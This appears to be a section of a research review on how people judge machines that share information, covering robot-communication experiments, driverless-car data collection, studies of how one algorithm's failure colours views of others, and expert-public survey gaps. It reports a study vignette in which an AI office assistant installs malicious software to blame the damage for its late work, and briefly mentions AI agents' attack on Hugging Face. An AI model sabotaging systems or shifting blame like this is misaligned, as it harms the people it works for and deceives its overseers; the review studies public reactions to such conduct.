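Agahari and colleagues recommend that companies promise specific results instead of naming technologies. For example, a messaging company could promise that only the sender and recipient can read a message. An independent body could then test the promise whatever method the company used, and people wouldn't need to learn about a new technology every few years. Agahari and colleagues also want regulators to certify such promises and investigate companies without waiting for complaints.

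The health data survey suggests that certificates may persuade few people to share more. Certificates could still be worthwhile, because most participants were willing to give their records to a non-profit that had promised them nothing, and an inspection that finds a serious flaw protects these people even if they never hear of it.

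## How people judge machines that share what they know

People may accept one machine recording information about them but dislike it sharing that information with other machines. Researchers have rarely asked about this directly. In *Covert Robot-Robot Communication* (2015), Williams, Briggs and Scheutz noted that "very little work" had examined how people see robots that communicate with each other, and communication is only the first step towards learning from each other. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns robots that pass on messages or cars that film the street. The largest experiments examine how people judge other AIs after hearing that one has failed.

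### Robots that communicate without speaking

In *Is Robot Telepathy Acceptable?* (2014), Williams, Briggs and colleagues asked 28 students and staff at Tufts University to direct two robots in a mock nuclear disaster. Each participant decided which robot would look for survivors and which for radiation, and in what order each would search the four quarters of a room full of cardboard boxes. Only one robot, VGo, came to collect the instructions. It explained that the other, Roompi, was still charging, and said it would pass the instructions on.

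For half of the participants, VGo then drove up to Roompi and repeated the orders aloud. For the other half, Roompi was already following its orders when the participant walked in, implying that the robots had communicated silently. People in a nearby room were actually steering both robots. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how trustworthy, cooperative, efficient or creepy they found the robots. The researchers took this to suggest that silent communication is acceptable.

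A sample of 28 people is small for that conclusion. With 14 in each group, the test can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a survey rating. The 2014 paper also claims that silent communication made VGo seem much creepier once the analysis accounted for the gender that participants attributed to each robot. But the test it reports compares men's and women's ratings of the two robots, not silent communication with speech.

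Another problem was that VGo was taller and sleeker than Roompi and also did most of the talking, so nobody could tell whether people were reacting to its looks or its role. For the 2015 paper, the researchers recruited 28 more people and swapped the roles, so that Roompi collected the instructions. Across all 56 participants, the average creepiness rating was 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 9 when the robots communicated silently and 2.12 when they spoke. Silence still had no significant effect on trust, cooperation or efficiency.

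Even the silent robots were therefore much closer to "not creepy" than to "creepy". The researchers made four predictions, and only this one came true. If none of the four effects were real, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would look this strong. Williams and colleagues recommend that robots working with people speak aloud unless there is evidence that they needn't. This seems a sensible default, but it rests on one modest difference.

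Earlier experiments had found that people didn't object to robots communicating silently. In one, people filled in surveys while three small robots wandered around them, beeping occasionally. Some people learned that the robots were communicating over the internet and others that they weren't, but this made no difference to their opinions. Most assumed that the robots were beeping to each other anyway. Williams and colleagues argue that those people had no reason to care what the robots communicated, whereas their own participants needed the message to get through. The robots were physically close in both experiments, so whether people depend on the robots may matter more than how near they are.

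### When the message is about you

In *From One to Another*, Tan, Reig and colleagues studied a robot that passes on a person's details, which relates more closely to the privacy questions of the previous section. A humanoid robot asked people for their name, destination and preferred walking speed, then summoned a second, wheeled robot to guide them. The first robot either recited the request aloud, announced that it had sent the information, or did neither. The researchers obtained 36 usable sessions, 12 for each version.

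People liked the first robot better when it recited the request (6.60 out of 9) than when it kept silent (4.55), and found it less mean. In the final questionnaire, they also rated the second robot as more competent if the first had recited the request or only announced the transfer, but this wasn't clear in their ratings after each trial. Trust in the second robot did not differ significantly, though it was already about 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

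The robots coordinated by wireless signal in every version, so the speech was only for the listener's benefit. It made people like the robot more without giving them evidence of what information the two machines had shared. Of the 36 participants, 34 believed that the second robot knew their destination, but only 17 believed that it knew their name, even though some versions of the first robot's speech mentioned the name. Several explained that a robot that couldn't speak had no reason to know their name. People seem to judge what a machine has learned from other machines by what they can see it do, but most of the information a networked machine receives has no visible use.

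People also found the second robot warmer and more likable when the first robot asked it politely and thanked it than when the first spoke on its behalf. Of the 36 participants, 24 preferred the guide from the polite version. A few found the exchange too long.

Appearance may have the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues cite research by Fraune and colleagues in which people viewed robots more negatively in a group of identical robots than alone or in a mixed group. This matters for fleets, whose members usually look alike. But robots can share a model without looking alike, or the reverse, so how people react to appearance is a poor guide to how they would react to the sharing itself.

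### Cars that film the street

Driverless cars record people who have not chosen to ride in them. In *Self-driving cars and data collection*, Bloom, Tan and colleagues (2017) surveyed 302 residents of cities with and without Uber's self-driving test fleets. They asked what residents thought such cars could sense and infer, and how comfortable they were with it.

People were most uneasy about the company using the recordings for something other than driving, such as recognising, identifying or tracking individuals and their vehicles. A car must detect pedestrians, but it doesn't need to identify them. Identification reveals more when cars are networked, because a thousand cars that pool their sightings of a passer-by could reconstruct much of that person's day, while a single car would record only where the person was at one moment.

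In the survey, 54% of participants said they would spend over five minutes using an online system to opt out of identifiable data collection. Five minutes is a fairly short time, and participants only had to say they would spend it. An opt-out is hard to build for pedestrians, because the car would have to identify them to know who had opted out.

Bloom and colleagues were also surprised to find that people who thought secondary uses more likely were more comfortable with them. Perhaps people get used to practices they think are common. Or perhaps those who find tracking disturbing prefer to believe that nobody does it. If the first explanation is right, telling people about tracking might calm them. If the second is right, it would upset those who had assumed it wasn't happening. A survey that asks about likelihood and comfort at the same time can't show which explanation is right. The answers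 also date from a time when few people had encountered a driverless car.

### What one failure does to the reputation of others

Larger experiments have tested whether people hold one machine's failure against another. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung told people about a mistake by an algorithm or by a human official, then asked them to judge a different algorithm or official. Most settings involved government services, such as calculating benefits or detecting fraud, and some studies used real news articles. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people generalised failures by algorithms more broadly than failures by humans.

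Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on research showing that people notice differences among members of their own group and tend to see outsiders as all the same. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various humans and algorithms, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.34 for the humans and 1.86 for the algorithms. The researchers distinguish seeing algorithms as all alike from a general dislike of them, since someone can do the first and still think well of algorithms. They also warn that if one agency's faulty software makes people expect the same from every agency, some may not apply for benefits they are entitled to.

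In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. Some participants read about an office assistant that installed malicious software on company computers so that it could blame the damage for its late work. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Sabotage by a chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbot assistants in general, sabotage by a human did the same for human assistants, and the two effects didn't differ significantly.

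The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, which had 684 participants. The researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans instead of assistants. Participants still held one AI's misconduct against AIs as a whole, but they no longer held one human's misconduct against humanity. Yet they judged the AI itself less harshly than the human who had done the same thing.

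The kind of mistake probably matters as well. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. When an AI failed at something easy for a person, they lowered their expectations of it too far. People may judge a robotaxi the same way if it stops at a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights, because any competent driver could get across. The failure is evidence of how the car copes with power cuts, but only weak evidence of how well it avoids cyclists.

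### When it makes sense to blame the others

Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, and the word is probably fair for the systems they studied. Government agencies buy their software from different contractors or write it themselves, so an error in one state's benefits system is weak evidence about another's. Machines in a fleet are different because they share what they have learned.

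Suppose that 1 driverless car in 100 would pass a stopped school bus because of a problem of its own, such as a dirty camera. Suppose also that there's a 1% chance that the current software makes every car in the fleet do so. Someone who sees one car pass a bus should then think a shared fault about as likely as a dirty camera. If the rival company's software has a 10% chance of the same fault whenever the first company's has it, the reasonable expectations are roughly these:

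| Which car comes next | Chance that it would pass the bus |
|---|---|
| Any car in the fleet, before the sighting | 2% |
| Another car in the fleet, after one sighting | 51% |
| Another car in the fleet, after two different cars did it | 99% |
| A rival company's car, after one sighting in the first fleet | 6% |
| Another car in the fleet, after one sighting and a repair that works nine times in ten | 6% |

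Given these figures, it is correct to treat the whole fleet as suspect, but not the rival's cars in the same way. Some suspicion of the rival is still reasonable. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different developers share more wrong answers than chance would produce, and driving systems may have common blind spots too.

People may find the last row the least intuitive. Just as a shared fault justifies blaming every car, a shared repair justifies forgiving every car, including the ones nobody has seen behave well. People may make some allowance for this. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an adviser make a mistake relied less on an algorithm afterwards than on a human, except when the algorithm could learn. The experiments described here don't show whether people would give the same credit to a machine that learned from another machine's mistake,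 which would be closer to collective learning.

Even the double standard in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment could be partly reasonable. Suppose someone believes that 1% of humans and 1% of AIs would sabotage their colleagues, but bases the first figure on the equivalent of 1,000 people and the second on the equivalent of only ten AIs. If they then see one new saboteur of each kind, the same rule raises their estimate to 1.1% for humans and 10% for AIs. Longoni and colleagues allowed for the underlying rate of failure in one of their studies, but people can estimate the same rate with different degrees of certainty.

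To generalise well from one machine to others, people need to know which machines share a model, and this is hard to see from outside. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people in the US scenarios of different ways an AI product can fail. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that don't, such as how developers collect and use data. Such a user would assume that two chatbots with different names were unrelated even if they ran the same model, and would mistake unrelated chatbots with similar screens for the same thing. A public record of which products run which model would help people direct their distrust at the right machines.

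### The Borg and the newspapers

Soltoggio and colleagues themselves brought up the Borg in their 2024 article, and news coverage led with the comparison. The Borg are *Star Trek* villains who share a single mind and absorb other species by force. The comparison conveys how quickly one member's knowledge could reach the others, but it suggests nearly the opposite of the proposal, in which the agents stay independent. A fleet of cars that all download the same model from one company is more like the Borg than the collective the researchers proposed.

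Most research on AI in the press counts what newspapers print, so it doesn't show whether alarming stories frighten readers or change what they believe. Newspapers may also print such stories because their readers are already worried. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises several analyses of press coverage, with differing results. Three decades of coverage in The New York Times were more positive than negative. Newspaper headlines after the launch of ChatGPT covered AI more often and more negatively than before, and often portrayed it as opaque and beyond human control. Articles in the magazine WIRED became both more positive and more negative. These differences may come from the choice of publications and years.

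There is better evidence that the content of a story can change opinions. In the studies by Longoni and colleagues that used real news articles, reading about one algorithm's failure lowered people's expectations of another algorithm. Those studies measured the effect of reported facts soon after reading, and a *Star Trek* reference might have a larger or smaller effect. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same description of collective learning, mention the Borg to only one, and ask both for their opinions immediately and again a month later.

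### Benefits, values and experience

Brauner and colleagues also ran a survey of their own, in which 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rated possible developments in AI. There were 71 of these, from new jobs to the destruction of humanity, and each person rated 15. The averages below use a scale from −100 to 100:

| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen within ten years? | 13 | 25 |
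| How risky is it? | 35 | 19 |
| How useful is it? | −5 | 15 |
| Is it good or bad overall? | −20 | −4 |

The experts were more favourable than the public on every question, but they too were slightly negative overall. They also thought it less likely that humans would lose control of AI.

Perceived usefulness best predicted people's overall opinion. It had about twice the weight of perceived risk in the public's answers and about three times in the experts'. On this evidence, a keyboard company might win more support by showing that shared learning improves typing than by explaining that a leak is unlikely. However, the same people rated usefulness, risk and overall value, and members of the public who saw more benefit in AI also tended to see less risk. A general liking for AI could therefore explain all three ratings, and changing one might not change the others.

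Explaining the technology better won't necessarily remove the gap between experts and everyone else. Brauner and colleagues cite older research on nanotechnology and nuclear waste, in which disagreements about risk came partly from people's values as well as their knowledge. Someone who objects to a company gaining control over thousands of machines may fully understand federated averaging. According to another study they cite, people trust AI more in personal, everyday applications than when companies and governments use it.

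The link between knowledge and attitudes differed between technologies. People who knew more about driverless cars tended to trust them more and see less risk in them, but people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks. People who had used ChatGPT saw its benefits more clearly, though people who expect benefits are also more likely to try it.

The Tufts experiments provide some stronger, though limited, evidence on how experience with a robot affects people's views of it, because the researchers decided which robot each participant dealt with. People rated the robot they had talked to as more helpful than the other one, about 8.1 against 7.3 out of 9, whichever robot it was. They also found it more attentive and more cooperative. If this holds more widely, people may grow fonder of the machine they deal with but not of the network it belongs to.

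The public was already cautious about AI before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, 50% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. These figures cover AI in general, so they can't show how many people object to machines that learn from one another.

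These studies also can't show what people thought of the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The experiments on generalisation suggest that people would trust other companies' agents somewhat less, as well as OpenAI's. The German survey came out a year too early to test this, and Li and colleagues report a single survey with no earlier round for comparison. A proper test would put the same questions to similar groups before and after the news broke, and ask separately about OpenAI's agents, other companies' agents and machines that had nothing to do with the attack.
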